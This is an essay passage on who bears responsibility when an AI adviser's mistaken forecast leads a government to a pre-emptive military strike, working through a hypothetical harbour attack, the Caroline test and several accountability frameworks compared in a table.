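People affected by a decision also have no way to argue with the machine. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA describes someone whose application a computer has decided. The applicant probably can't ask the computer for its reasons, gains nothing by blaming it and may not know whom to petition instead. AIhub warns that "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible for it. Leaders can benefit from this by encouraging the illusion that the machine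 decided.

The recommendation can be more useful as evidence. Like a radar reading, a warning from a system with a published record of accuracy could help show that an attack was coming. But a system is unlikely to have such a record for decisions about war because, as Müller and colleagues point out, each one typically involves a new enemy.

Even an excellent forecast would support only part of the case for striking first. The government would also have to show that nothing short of force would have prevented the attack, that the harm was proportionate, and that the danger of waiting justified the risk of being wrong. The classic legal test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that left "no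 moment for deliberation", which a probability alone cannot establish.

Outsiders also need details they can check. When Colin Powell argued for war with Iraq at the Security Council in February 2003, he showed satellite pictures and played intercepted conversations. Much of his case was wrong, but experts could dispute particular claims, such as the purpose of some aluminium tubes, though their objections did not prevent the war. If he had cited only a classified model's estimate that the danger was 92 per cent, they would have had no particular claims to dispute.

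### A mistaken forecast of attack

Suppose an AI adviser forecasts a 92 per cent chance that an enemy fleet will leave port and attack within three days. The prime minister orders a strike on the harbour that night, and 200 sailors and dockworkers die. A month later, the government learns from captured orders that the fleet was preparing for an exercise. Governments will rarely learn this much. Müller and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove such a forecast wrong after a pre-emptive strike, because nobody can observe what the enemy would have done without the strike.

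An inquiry then finds four failures:

- The developer's tests had shown that the model often mistook exercises for attacks. The company left this out of the documents it gave the government.
- The integrator had connected the system to ship-tracking data but not to diplomatic messages, one of which announced the exercise. She reported the omission and asked for two more weeks, and a senior official refused.
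- The chief of naval intelligence forwarded the forecast under his own name without reading the reports behind it.
- The prime minister asked nobody for a separate estimate, although by the forecast's own account she might have had up to three days.

The table applies each approach to all four. Devitt's conditions mainly concern the people who operate AI systems, so using these conditions to judge a developer extends her account.

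| | Leader wholly responsible | Devitt's conditions | Proxy responsibility | Integrators' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Answers for everything | To blame, because her haste kept her uninformed | Answers for the order | Answers for ignoring the need for independent checks |
| Intelligence chief | Answers only to her | To blame if he had time to read the reports | Answers for the forecast he endorsed | Answers for passing it on unchecked |
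| Integrator | Escapes public blame | Little blame, because she could not delay the system | Answers for the missing connection if she accepted that role | Met her duty to warn, though the system was unfit |
| Developer | Escapes public blame | To blame for hiding a known fault | Answers for the model as part of the wider web | Answers for withholding the test results |

Blaming only the leader gives the worst result here, because the company would have no reason to disclose its next fault. The other approaches mostly fit together. Devitt's conditions help decide whom it is fair to blame, and integrators' duties give the inquiry something definite to check. Proxy responsibility adds anyone who had agreed to answer for the system. If an oversight body had approved the system, the body's director would have to explain why she had not demanded the test results. The official who refused the extra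 two weeks would also have to answer, although most accounts of the people around an AI system omit him.

The developer might claim that nobody could have foreseen this particular chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused developers because the harm came about in a new or obscure way. The claim would be especially weak here because the company had already seen the model make the same kind of mistake.

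The state would have to answer too. The law professor Ashley Deeks contributed a brief to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of recommendations for the Australian government. She thinks a state that resorts to force because of an AI error has probably committed an internationally wrongful act, unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. The prime minister's mistake was honest but hardly reasonable, since her own government had received notice of the exercise. Deeks also recommends contracts that require developers to disclose their data, training processes and systems' limitations. Such disclosure might have revealed the fault before the strike.

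In another version of the case, nobody was careless. The developer disclosed every test, the integrator connected every source, and the enemy never announced its exercise. The intelligence chief read the reports and agreed with the forecast, as did two independent teams, and the prime minister ordered the strike only when she thought she could wait no longer. The forecast was still a false alarm, as about eight in every hundred of the system's 92 per cent forecasts will be if those forecasts are accurate.

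Nobody deserves blame for the deaths in this version, so the responsibility gap that Matthias described is real, though it could also have arisen if the staff had used no software. The prime minister still owes the dead sailors' families an account of what she knew and why she did not wait, which she can give only if someone kept the records. Compensation is less certain because, on Deeks's view, a state that made an honest and reasonable mistake might not have acted unlawfully. The families' claim could then depend on whether the government had adopted the kind of restitution policy that Müller and colleagues recommend.
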